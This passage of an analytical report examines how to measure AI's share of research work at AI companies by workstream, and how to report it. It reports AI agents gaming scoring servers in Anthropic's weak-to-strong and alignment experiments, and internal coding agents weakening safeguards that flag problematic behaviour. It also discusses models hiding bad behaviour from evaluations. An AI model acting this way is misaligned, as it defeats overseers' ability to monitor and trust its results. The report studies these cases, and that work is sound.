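The 30% figure does not apply directly to AI companies, because the study does not cover internal-only software, which includes most of the infrastructure for training models, and because fixing a training script leads to an experiment rather than a release. But the comparison shows how much a result can depend on the stage of the process being measured. Anthropic's 8-fold figure counts merged lines of code, near the top of the table, where the effects are largest. A count of product features in use or experiments completed would probably show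 a smaller increase.

### Whether these gains matter for research

It is reasonable to argue that measures of research automation should ignore both workstreams, because companies that train no AI models are also producing far more code. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. A rise in AI-written product code at an AI company may therefore show only that its programmers use the same tools as everyone else.

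Infrastructure work is closer to research than product code is, but an agent can restart a crashed run without working out how to train a better model. People still decide which ideas to test and whether the results are convincing. If those decisions matter most for progress, a company could automate nearly all of its infrastructure work and still depend on human researchers.

Infrastructure affects almost every experiment. Well before coding agents existed, Olsson (2017), in *Engineering at OpenAI*, listed computing clusters and software for distributed training among the ways engineers could speed up AI research. Olsson treated slow, repetitive or fragile experiments as signs of an engineering problem. Anthropic now goes further and argues that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because they determine how many experiments researchers can run and how soon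 they get results.

Product code can support AI research indirectly, because revenue from products pays for chips, some of which go to research. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

This link is much weaker than the one for infrastructure. Customers may pay mainly for a better model, so faster work on the app around it may not raise revenue much. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Even if faster product work raised an AI company's revenue by 10%, and its research computing power also grew by 10%, research would speed up by only about 4% in the model Tadepalli uses, where progress depends on computing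 power raised to the power of 0.45.

It therefore makes sense to leave most product code out of a figure for research automation, apart from coding tools that the company's own researchers use. Any estimate of the pace of research should include infrastructure, but count it separately from research decisions. Infrastructure also matters for human control, because agents that maintain it can work inside the systems used to train and monitor models. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

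### A shorter experiment cycle

Infrastructure can matter a lot even when people make every research decision. In a hypothetical example, a research team runs one experiment at a time, and each cycle takes ten working days. Agents then take over most of the setup and repairs.

| Step | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing the experiment | 2 | 2 |
| Setting it up on the cluster | 1 | 0.2 |
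| Running it | 4 | 4 |
| Diagnosing and repairing crashes | 2 | 0.3 |
| Interpreting the results | 1 | 1 |
| Whole cycle | 10 | 7.5 |

The cycle is now 2.5 days shorter, so the team can complete 40 experiments in 300 working days instead of 30. AI still makes none of the research decisions, so a measure of who chooses the experiments would show none of this gain. A count of AI-written lines might also leave out most of it if many of the repairs were as small as a corrected flag.

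The team may not need more chips to run the extra experiments. If its chips used to sit idle during repairs, each experiment occupied them for six days, so 30 experiments took 180 days a year. Each experiment now occupies them for 4.3 days, so 40 take 172 days. But if other teams used the chips during repairs, this team's experiments used only 120 days of chip time a year before and would now use at least 160. Some of the team's gain would then come at the other teams' expense, unless the company bought more chips.

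A third more experiments may also produce less than a third more progress, because researchers tend to test their most promising ideas first. Amdahl's law limits further gains. Even if agents cut the time spent on setup and repairs to zero, the cycle would be only about 1.43 times as fast as it was at the start.

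## Evaluation and safety research

A separate automation figure for evaluation and safety work could show whether AI speeds up that work as much as it speeds up work on model capabilities. If the figure came with some detail about review, it could also show whether people still check the results.

### Comparing uplift in safety and capability work

The simplest way to make the comparison that Chan and colleagues recommend is a ratio:

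ratio = uplift in safety teams / uplift in capability teams

A company can calculate the ratio of how much AI helps its safety teams to how much it helps its capabilities teams. At a ratio of 1, AI helps both groups equally. Below 1, it shifts the company's research towards capabilities, even if it helps the safety teams a lot. The company has to decide who belongs in each group, which isn't always obvious because developers can reuse an evaluation as a training signal.

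Here is an invented example:

| | Safety teams | Capability teams |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 20 | 100 |
| Uplift | 2 | 3 |
| Equivalent number of researchers without AI | 40 | 300 |

The ratio is 2/3. Without AI, the company would do one unit of safety work for every five units of capability work. With AI, it does one for every 7.5, even though its safety teams produce twice as much. To get back to one for every five, it would need 30 safety researchers instead of 20.

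Even a ratio of 1 might not be enough, since safety teams might need the larger uplift just to stay level. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect alignment research to get harder as models become more capable, because stronger models have more ways to misbehave and produce work that is harder to judge.

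If a company measures both uplifts with staff surveys, some errors cancel out in the ratio. If everyone in the example overstated their gain by half, the answers would be 3 and 4.5, and the ratio would still be 0.67. But one group may overstate its gain more than the other. In METR's survey of technical workers, its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other subgroup. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about its earlier findings on overestimation, but they may also do different tasks from other respondents. Safety researchers at an AI company could differ from their colleagues in the same ways. If AI doubled output in both groups, and only the capability researchers overstated the gain by half, the survey would still produce the 2 and 3 in the table.

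Testing agents on both kinds of research task avoids relying on self-reports. Chan and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward, but they want more tests of safety work such as interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Test designers may also favour safety tasks that are easy to score, which are probably the ones agents do best.

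Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published figures in 2026 for uplift or AI's share of the work in their evaluation or safety teams. Neither Anthropic's March poll nor OpenAI's count of agent-workdays reports these teams separately, and OpenAI's tally of safety contributions does not give AI's share of them, so outsiders can't calculate either figure for any of the three companies. The closest substitute is a pair of Anthropic experiments on how well agents do specific safety research tasks.

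### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published the first of these, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find out how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The problem is a proxy for a future one, in which people have to supervise models smarter than they are.

Both models were small and publicly available, and the strong one had about eight times as many parameters as the weak one. In the main task, a model sees two chat replies and predicts which is better. The weak model labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model has to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

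gap recovered = (strong model's result with the method − weak model's result) / (strong model's result when trained on correct labels − weak model's result)

For instance, if the weak model got 60% of the answers right and the strong model got 80% after training on correct labels, a method that got the strong model to 75% would recover three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. The agents had recovered 97% of the gap after 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

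These numbers do not measure uplift. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours combined, a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers also tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

People had already turned the problem into something agents could optimise by choosing the question and the data and writing the scoring rubric. They also gave each agent a different rough direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single, objective measure of success.

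The results transferred only partly. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, but their second-best made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, the score improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues, however, report that it had recovered 78% of the gap in the original setting, so the method behind the 97% may never have been tested on the production systems. They suspect that the transfer failed because their way of getting the model's own judgements was too crude, and that the idea may still work.

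The agents also cheated, so someone had to check how they got their scores, even when the scoring was clear. Some changed their answer to a single test question and resubmitted, because a higher score would show that the new answer was correct. The coding task required them to train a model to judge whether code was correct, but some ran the code instead. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

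### Whether safety work will keep pace

Chan and colleagues expect safety work to lag because its success is harder to measure. Bowkis and colleagues explain the difficulty by distinguishing "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Much capability research is crisp, since researchers can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Safety researchers can't test a powerful model by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. Models may also hide bad behaviour, so a better test result could come from a safer model or from one that hides more.

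OpenAI gives the main reason for optimism: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." An agent that is good at debugging and running experiments can do this work for safety teams as well as other AI research teams. But OpenAI adds that it "cannot assume" alignment and safety progress will keep pace.

Anthropic's second experiment, from August 2026, supports the optimists on problems that already have benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For all ten problems, the best method also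 improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

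Another test was closer to real model development. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This result makes the failed transfer in April less discouraging, although the two experiments tackled different problems.

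The methods behind the August results may have damaged models' general abilities more than the headline result indicates. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged these abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but chance alone is unlikely to explain drops in all ten cases.

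The agents also benefited from short experiments that used few resources, but Chen and colleagues warn that this advantage may not last. Some harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

AI will most likely speed up some safety work as much as capability work and other safety work far less. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, but when models designed evaluations in METR's recent tests, METR's staff considered none of them useful. By Amdahl's law, a safety team that did half of its work five times as fast and the rest at the same speed would be only 1.67 times as fast overall. A single figure for safety work would not show which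 half was limiting the speedup.

### Two meanings of high automation

A high automation figure for product code mostly means that people write less of the code themselves. For evaluation, it can mean that a company tests its models more widely, that its staff understand the tests less, or both.

Suppose a company's staff ran 50 evaluations on last year's model and spent four hours checking each. This year, agents write and run 1,000 evaluations, and the staff use the same 200 hours to check 100 of them for two hours each. The company runs 20 times as many evaluations and checks twice as many, but each check is half as long and nobody checks the other 900. It could report that AI runs 100% of its evaluations whether its staff checked 100 of them or none.

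Automation can make checking easier. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs of their work, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Staff who no longer run routine tests also have more time for review. But people who stop building the tests may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice when one is wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI errors may be harder to catch than human ones, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Training a model on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave those they don't. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which could reveal the test to the model.

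Wider coverage can create false confidence. Suppose a company uses three evaluations, each of which misses 10% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, only one dangerous model in 1,000 passes all three. If all three have the same blind spot, one in ten passes, and adding more evaluations with that blind spot would not change the figure. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more of these shared errors, because copies of a model have the same training, and the overlap is harder to see in a very large body of evidence.

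In Anthropic's August experiment, Claude models both proposed methods and helped evaluate them. They screened the methods for cheating and served as auditor and judge in Petri, a tool that tests a model's behaviour in simulated conversations. Some of the benchmarks scored answers with fixed rules, which gave a partly independent check. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique.

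Chen and colleagues tried to keep the work understandable. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it could not change after seeing the results. A monitor rejected code that differed materially from the paper's description. A person could find out what any of the 1,601 methods did, though this does not mean anyone has read them all. Another automated review found cheating in 39 cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this review caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

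An automation figure for evaluation is much more useful alongside figures on review. Chan and colleagues suggest recording how much time researchers spend checking AI's output, and what share of that output is found defective at each level of review. The defect share can be misleading, because work that nobody checks can appear to have no defects. To account for this, the invented company could closely examine a random 50 of its 900 unchecked evaluations. If five were flawed, it could estimate that about 90 of the 900 were. The true number might be higher, since existing checks may catch human mistakes more reliably than AI's.

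## What counts as AI research and development

Before a company can report how much of its AI research is done by AI, it has to decide which work counts as AI research. Chan and colleagues define AI research and development as the activities involved in developing and improving AI systems, including research on safety and security. Few people would dispute this definition, but it leaves some cases unclear. For example, someone who makes a coding agent better at editing files is improving an AI system, even if its underlying model doesn't change.

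### Who counts as a researcher

Published definitions of a researcher differ. Chan and colleagues would exclude anyone who builds products, features or services on top of existing AI systems, along with business, operational, marketing and legal staff. OpenAI calls every member of its research organisation a "researcher", including some people who build research infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work.

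Suppose an invented company wants to report what share of its researchers hand most of their coding to agents.

| Group | Staff | Hand most coding to agents |
|---|---|---|
| People who design and train models | 200 | 80 |
| Research infrastructure engineers | 150 | 120 |
| Project managers and support staff in research | 50 | 10 |
| Engineers building a coding agent for sale | 100 | 90 |

If only the people who design and train models count, the share is 40%. Adding the infrastructure engineers raises it to 57%, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues' rule would give if project managers count as operational staff. Under OpenAI's rule, the managers and support staff count too, and the share is 52.5%. If the company then moves the coding-agent team into its research organisation without changing how anyone works, the share under OpenAI's rule rises to 60%.

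OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday has the same weakness. If managers and support staff worked a quarter of the human hours and ran no agents, the ratio for everyone else would be about 4.1. OpenAI's report does not give the make-up of its research organisation, so outsiders can't make this correction.

Statisticians avoid part of the problem by dividing research staff into roles. *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025) is draft guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that has since published a final version. The draft defines researchers as the people responsible for formulating, planning or overseeing research and development projects. Technicians carry out scientific and technical tasks under the researchers' guidance, and other staff provide clerical and administrative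 support. A senior software engineer can therefore count as a researcher while a junior programmer on the same project counts as a technician.

This narrower meaning of "researcher" is useful for measuring automation, because AI may take over most of the technicians' work while people still make the researchers' decisions. A company could publish a figure for each role and avoid arguing over who counts as a researcher.

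### Definitions from statistics and tax law

Governments have long needed a line between research and ordinary business, because they publish statistics on research spending and offer tax relief for it. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for the statistics, defines research and development as creative and systematic work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge and devise new applications of it. The work has to meet five criteria:

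1. It is novel, meaning that a business aims at findings its industry does not already use.
2. It is creative, so it rests on ideas that are not obvious.
3. It is uncertain, because nobody can know the outcome, or the time and money needed, at the start.
4. It is systematic, with a plan, a budget and records.
5. It is transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers can use the results.

Inventing a better way to filter pretraining data could meet all five criteria, but running the same filter on next month's web pages would not, because that is routine data processing.

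Most product code also fails these criteria. Under the manual, a software project counts only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance. The manual excludes adding functions for users, building websites with existing tools and routine debugging of existing systems. The definition matters because software accounted for nearly 43% of US companies' research and development in 2021, according to the OECD draft.

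Routine software can still count as R&D if a research project needs it. For example, code that records readings from lab equipment may be unoriginal, but the experiment can't go ahead without it. Under the draft, a company first checks whether the project as a whole meets the five criteria, then whether the software is necessary for it, and finally whether the software serves only that project. If the software also has other uses, the company should count only part of the cost. By the same reasoning, repairing a crashed training run counts if the run belongs to a research project.

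This applies well to AI companies, and so does the manual's treatment of failure. A project whose hypothesis proves false is still research, even if none of its code reaches production.

The novelty criterion fits AI development less well. The manual excludes copying and reverse engineering, so if a company caught up with a rival by rebuilding a known training method, that work would not count as research. It would still make the company's models more capable, so anyone tracking the pace of AI development would want to know whether AI did the rebuilding.

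The manual also assumes that researchers are human, which is a worse problem. It states that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D" and that every project needs a researcher. Read literally, this means a project run entirely by agents would not be research. According to the OECD draft, automation could also make parts of machine-learning development so routine that they no longer qualify as R&D. Suppose agents take over 60 of a company's 100 research tasks and people do the other 40 by themselves. If the 60 tasks no longer count because they have become routine, AI's share of research falls from 60% to zero. A measure of automation therefore has to keep counting tasks after AI takes them over.

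The US research tax credit uses a different test. The federal regulation, the eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, requires a company to be uncertain at the outset about how to make or design something, and to evaluate alternatives to resolve that uncertainty. The company does not have to go beyond what skilled professionals in the field already know. This test is closer to everyday work at an AI company, where a team may try five settings for a training run without expecting to discover anything new to the field.

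At least 80% of the research activities on a product must be part of such experimentation. If they are, the remainder can qualify too. Otherwise, the company looks for a smaller part of the product that passes, which the regulation calls "shrinking back". In its example, a company develops a new carburettor and adapts a motorcycle engine to fit it. If the engine as a whole fails, the carburettor can still qualify. An AI company could treat a coding agent the same way. Most of the agent may have nothing to do with research, so the company could single out the feature that launches and compares training experiments.

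US tax rules that took effect in October 2016 set a higher bar for software that a company develops for internal use (IRS, 2016). Such software must be innovative and carry significant economic risk. "Internal use" here means general and administrative functions, such as accounting, payroll and legal services. Software that a company builds for use in its own qualifying research is exempt from the higher bar. An AI company can use the same distinction to count a tool for tracking experiments as part of research and exclude a payroll system, even though researchers use both.

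Chan and colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions could help make research spending comparable across companies. These definitions would help because companies already keep the records, but a tax figure alone would be a poor measure of automation. Under the 80% rule, all the work on a product can count as research when only four-fifths of it is experimentation. Fixing flaws in a product that is ready for sale doesn't qualify, so correcting a dangerous behaviour discovered after a model's release might not count. Companies also have a financial reason to claim as much as the rules allow.

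### Four tests and six hard cases

For measuring automation, AI research and development is best defined as work that aims to create or improve AI models, including their safety, or to produce the knowledge, data and tools for doing so. This is a test by purpose. There are three other obvious ways to draw the line:

- **Purpose:** what the work aims to improve.
- **Use:** who relies directly on the result. Work counts if they are developing models.
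- **Organisation:** which team did the work. It counts if the team belongs to the research organisation.
- **Place:** which code repository holds the work, or which cluster it ran on. It counts if these are for research.

The table applies the tests to six hard cases at an invented company. The company's product engineers build the coding agent, its infrastructure engineers belong to the research organisation, and its post-training team does the safety training. The company also generates synthetic data on the cluster that serves customers, and it helps a partner firm design chips.

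| Case | Purpose | Use | Organisation | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent sold to customers and used by researchers | Out | Partly in | Out | Out |
| Low-level chip code for both training and customer traffic | Partly in | Partly in | In | Partly in |
| Evaluation reused as a reward in training | In, as evaluation | In, as evaluation and post-training | In, as evaluation | In, as evaluation |
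| Synthetic training data | In | In | In | Out |
| Safety training that changes the released model | In, as safety | Out | In, as post-training | In, as post-training |
| AI-assisted chip design | In | Unknown for years | Out | Out |

Three of the four tests exclude the coding agent because the company built it to sell. Chan and colleagues' headcount rule would probably also exclude the engineers who build Codex and Claude Code. Chan and colleagues call both tools products, but also describe software engineering, which the tools automate, as a key component of AI research. If so, an engineer whose improvements save every researcher an hour a day would not count. The use test includes the agent, but because it is a yes-or-no rule, it would also include features that only customers need, such as a page for managing a team's subscriptions.

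The chip code tells the chips how to carry out the model's arithmetic, and faster code makes it cheaper both to train the model and to run it for customers. The organisation test counts all of this code as research only because the company's infrastructure engineers belong to its research division. At a company with identical code but a separate infrastructure division, the same test would count none of it. The code repository can't be used to separate the two uses because they share the same files, but an analyst can use cluster logs to measure how much chip time each one takes. Under a broad definition, the customer side might also count, as Epoch AI includes keeping customer services stable in its list of AI research tasks.

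Suppose a safety team writes a test for deception, and the post-training team later rewards models for passing it. The test is clearly research and development, and the only doubt is which workstream it belongs to. Counting the whole effort as post-training would deny the safety team credit for its work, while counting it all as evaluation would make some post-training work look like safety work. The US tax rules on software offer a good solution, because they classify software by what the company intended when development began and treat later improvements for a new purpose as separate work. Under the same approach, the original test would stay under evaluation, and turning it into a reward would count as post-training.

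According to the OECD draft, UK tax guidance counts testing as research if it feeds back into development, but not if it only confirms that the finished software works. A final safety check before release, such as checking that a model won't help build weapons, could therefore be excluded. The draft also compares evaluating machine-learning models to phase 3 clinical trials, the large trials before a drug's approval, which the Frascati manual counts as research by convention. The comparison with trials is the better guide for AI companies, because outsiders particularly need to know whether people or AI systems carry out the final checks.

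The use test misclassifies safety training as product work because customers rely directly on the released model. By the same reasoning, the final pretraining run would be product work, which can't be right. The organisation and place tests count safety training as research and development, but they classify it as post-training because of who did it and where. Only the purpose test classifies it as safety work. Even purpose can be unclear, since training a model to follow instructions more closely may make it both safer and more useful.

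AI-assisted chip design can lead to better chips, which speed up the training of later models, so it counts as AI research and development under the purpose test. But by the same argument, the design of cooling systems and power stations would count too. Chip design also can't be classified by how the chips are used while the design work is being done, because nobody knows how buyers will divide a chip's time between training and other work until the chip exists.

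Chan and colleagues describe AI research as a process that runs from ideas through experiments to the analysis of results, and chip design is not one of its steps. They also mention a broader measure of how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain, and chip design fits better there. A company should report its figures for chip design next to those for AI research, since more computing power can speed up every workstream, but it should not add the two together.

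Purpose is the best main test of what counts as AI research and development, supplemented by use when work has more than one purpose. Organisation and place are still good defaults for most work, which isn't borderline, because companies already have staff lists and job logs. An auditor can check these records more easily than someone's account of what a project was for.

### Ingredient or researcher

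Synthetic training data is text, code or other material that one model generates to train another. Producing it is part of developing a model, so this work passes the purpose test. AI plays a large part in making the data, but that does not mean AI did the research.

Suppose an engineer wants to make a model better at geometry. She has an existing model write a million practice problems, filters out the bad ones, trains small models on several mixtures of the data and picks the mixture that works best. She did the research, even though AI wrote nearly all of the data. The existing model was a source of training data, and her job would have been much the same if she had bought the problems from a textbook publisher.

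Suppose instead that she asks an agent only to improve the model's performance on geometry. The agent works out that the model lacks practice with three-dimensional shapes, writes a program to generate suitable problems, compares the mixtures and recommends one. The final data could be identical to hers, but AI would have done much of the research. The agents in Anthropic's August 2026 alignment experiment also count as doing research, because they proposed training methods and could revise their ideas after testing them.

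Whether a model is doing AI research and development or serving as a tool depends on who decided what to make and who judged whether it worked. The same test applies to models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Such a model may score millions of attempts in a single run, but it is a training tool if people wrote the scoring rules and chose the tasks.

A contractor who writes 500 sample answers to someone else's specification is not a researcher in the OECD's sense, and neither is a model that does the same job. One objection is that companies used to pay people to write training examples, so a model that now writes them has taken over some of the work of developing AI, which is what AI research automation means. Chan and colleagues list generating datasets among the tasks involved in designing experiments. The objection is partly correct, because a company could fairly report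 that AI has automated most of its data writing.

Many agents fall between an ingredient and a researcher, and the OECD's category of technician describes them well. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is a technician's role, though a demanding one. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it describes that system as working under human supervision too. We can't tell from the name alone whether it will choose its own research questions.

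Counting synthetic data generation together with the work of research agents could badly distort a measure of automation based on computing power. Suppose a company uses 20 units of computing power a month on research agents and 30 on generating synthetic data. If it increases the amount for synthetic data to 80, its internal use of models doubles from 50 units to 100, while its agents do exactly as much as before. Growth in internal use is a useful sign of automation only if the company counts synthetic data separately.

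### Rules for mixed work

The chip code and the coding agent serve both research and customers, so no definition will sort them cleanly into one or the other. A company can classify such work by its main purpose, split it by use, or report it in a separate "shared" category.

Suppose the invented company completes 1,000 tasks that are purely research, and AI does 400 of them. It also completes 500 tasks on the chip code, and AI does 400 of those. Training and experiments use 60% of the chip time that relies on this code, and customers use the rest.

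| Rule | Tasks counted as research | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | 1,500 | 53% |
| Split by use | 1,300 | 49% |
| Shared category | 1,000, with 500 shared | 40% of research, 80% of shared work |

The simplest rule is to assign work to its main purpose. According to the OECD draft, Australia has a similar rule for tax relief, under which some activities that are not research themselves can qualify if their dominant purpose is to support research. The weakness of this rule is that a small change near the halfway point can change the result sharply. If the research share of chip time fell from 60% to 49%, all 500 shared tasks would stop counting as research, and AI's share of research would fall from 53% to 40% even though AI was doing the same work.

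Splitting by use avoids the jump, since the same slip would lower AI's share only from 49% to about 48%. US tax rules show how a company might do this for software that serves both administrative functions and outside users. The company first separates any part that only outsiders use. For the rest, it can claim a quarter of the qualifying research costs if it expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of use, which it might estimate from processing time or data transferred. Separating the parts that can be separated and estimating use of the rest is a good procedure for AI companies too. The flat quarter is less useful because it stays the same whether outsiders account for 10% of use or 90%.

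The Frascati manual has another way of splitting costs, which counts only the extra cost of the research. For example, if the first of a new line of nuclear power stations is both an experiment and an ordinary source of electricity, only the extra cost of the experimental part counts. This method could give a very low figure for the chip code. If customer traffic alone would have required 450 of the 500 tasks, only 50 would count as research. But training alone might also have required 450, and if the company started from training, those 450 would count as research and only 50 would be left for customers. The figure depends on which use the company treats as the normal one.

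Splitting a shared resource by use works better for chips than for software, because an hour of chip time spent on training is no longer available to customers. A coding agent doesn't get used up in this way. If researchers account for 2% of the agent's use, a split would credit research with 2% of the work of building it, even though every researcher can use the whole agent.

A shared category is therefore the best choice for large pieces of mixed work. Readers can see that AI does 40% of the pure research and 80% of the shared work. If the company also publishes the 60% figure for chip time, they can calculate the other two results themselves. But the category could grow until it holds half the company's work, and readers would then learn little about research from the breakdown.

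Two of the older rules can limit what counts as AI research and development. The test in the OECD draft is whether the research would be viable without the software. Applied strictly, this might exclude a coding agent, because researchers could go back to writing code by hand. AI companies would do better to ask whether research would slow down substantially without the software. The US list of general and administrative functions would exclude payroll and accounting systems, however much the company depends on them.

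Companies may reply that any such line is artificial. In correspondence with the US financial regulator in 2016, Amazon declined to identify its research and development costs separately. It argued that it researches, designs, develops and maintains products at the same time, so any dividing line would be imprecise. An AI company could make the same argument with some justification, because a single model may serve customers and help build its successor on the same day. But the OECD draft notes that Amazon reports amounts of research tax credits in its accounts, so the company evidently draws some line for tax purposes.

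A company doesn't need to measure every overlap. If two teams share a short script, assigning the work to its main purpose is accurate enough. The coding agent and the chip code are worth measuring more carefully because they involve so much work that they could change the reported share by many percentage points.

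## Requiring reports by workstream

AI companies decide for themselves whether to publish figures on AI research automation and what to count. A law could require them to report figures by workstream on a common form. OpenAI already supports a weaker requirement. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a US federal law, proposes that companies publish reports on how they assess severe risks and "responsibly track progress towards RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Companies could redact trade secrets and security details from these reports.

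Under this wording, a company could comply by describing how it tracks progress, without publishing any results. The measurements would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models, and outside assessors would check them periodically. The blueprint leaves CAISI to work out what to measure, because policymakers can't yet measure this progress reliably. In a separate statement, OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules that include shared measures of this progress.

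The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the obligations the blueprint lists form a sequence with unstated prerequisites, and that requirements such as comparable transparency reports depend on those prerequisites. For research automation, one prerequisite is agreement on the categories.

Existing law requires less than the blueprint. Neither California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act nor the EU AI Act requires developers to report AI's share of research work, whether for a whole company or by workstream. The California law requires each large frontier developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send summaries of these assessments to the state, by default every three months. The EU AI Act mainly covers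 models placed on the European market, and exempts research and testing before that point. It requires some disclosure of the computing power used for training, and the accompanying code of practice covers systemic risks such as loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public document for both the California law and the EU code.

A federal law may not pass soon. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass a bill. The main federal arrangement so far is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September agreement between the president and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

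### A reporting form

The form below shows one quarter at the invented company used earlier to illustrate averages. The company has 1,000 technical staff, who each work 480 hours in the quarter. Some of its infrastructure software supports both research and customers, so the form lists that software on a separate "shared" line. For computing power, the form counts training, experiments and internal agents but not customer traffic.

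| Workstream | Weight (share of lines) | AI's share of lines | AI's share a year earlier, restated | Staff hours | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3% | 20% | 10% | 57,600 | 50% |
| Post-training | 5% | 50% | 30% | 86,400 | 30% |
| Evaluation and safety | 7% | 70% | 40% | 48,000 | 8% |
| Research infrastructure | 8% | 80% | 50% | 48,000 | 4% |
| Shared infrastructure | 12% | 80% | 55% | 72,000 | 3% |
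| Product code | 65% | 90% | 70% | 168,000 | 5% |
| Whole company | 100% | 82.5% | 60.7% | 480,000 | 100% |

The company must state the weights it used to calculate its average, and readers can substitute others, such as staff hours. The form also shows that pretraining accounts for only 3% of the code but 12% of the hours and half of the computing power, so readers would not mistake it for a minor activity.

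Counts of lines of code should include experimental scripts that never reach production. The computing power an agent uses should count towards the workstream it is working for, so repairing a pretraining run counts as pretraining. A company that logs agent hours, as OpenAI does, could add a column for them. For evaluation and safety, companies should also report how much of AI's output a person checked.

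Companies will sometimes have good reasons to change their definitions, and should then restate earlier figures. Suppose the invented company decides next year that its data-filtering code belongs to pretraining instead of research infrastructure. If the filtering code has as many lines as the existing pretraining code, and AI wrote 80% of them, AI's share of pretraining code jumps from 20% to 50% although nobody works differently. If the company also recalculates this year's figure under the new definition, readers see 50% in both years. The year-earlier column also uses this year's weights, so none of the rise from 60.7% to 82.5% comes from changes in the mix of work.

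A form like this can make rough numbers look exact. Anthropic's system for tracing code to Claude has gaps, and other companies' systems probably do too. If AI definitely wrote 20% of the pretraining code and another 10% can't be traced, AI's true share could be from 20% to 30%. The company should publish that range, or at least round to the nearest 5 percentage points and report the untraced share.

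Reporting survey results by workstream would not fix the framing and coarse questions that METR (2026) criticised in Anthropic's staff survey, and splitting the sample would increase the sampling error. Survey answers should therefore go in an appendix with the exact questions and the number of respondents. Caveats should also stay with the main figures, because people can easily repeat Anthropic's 8-fold rise in code per engineer without the warning that came with it.

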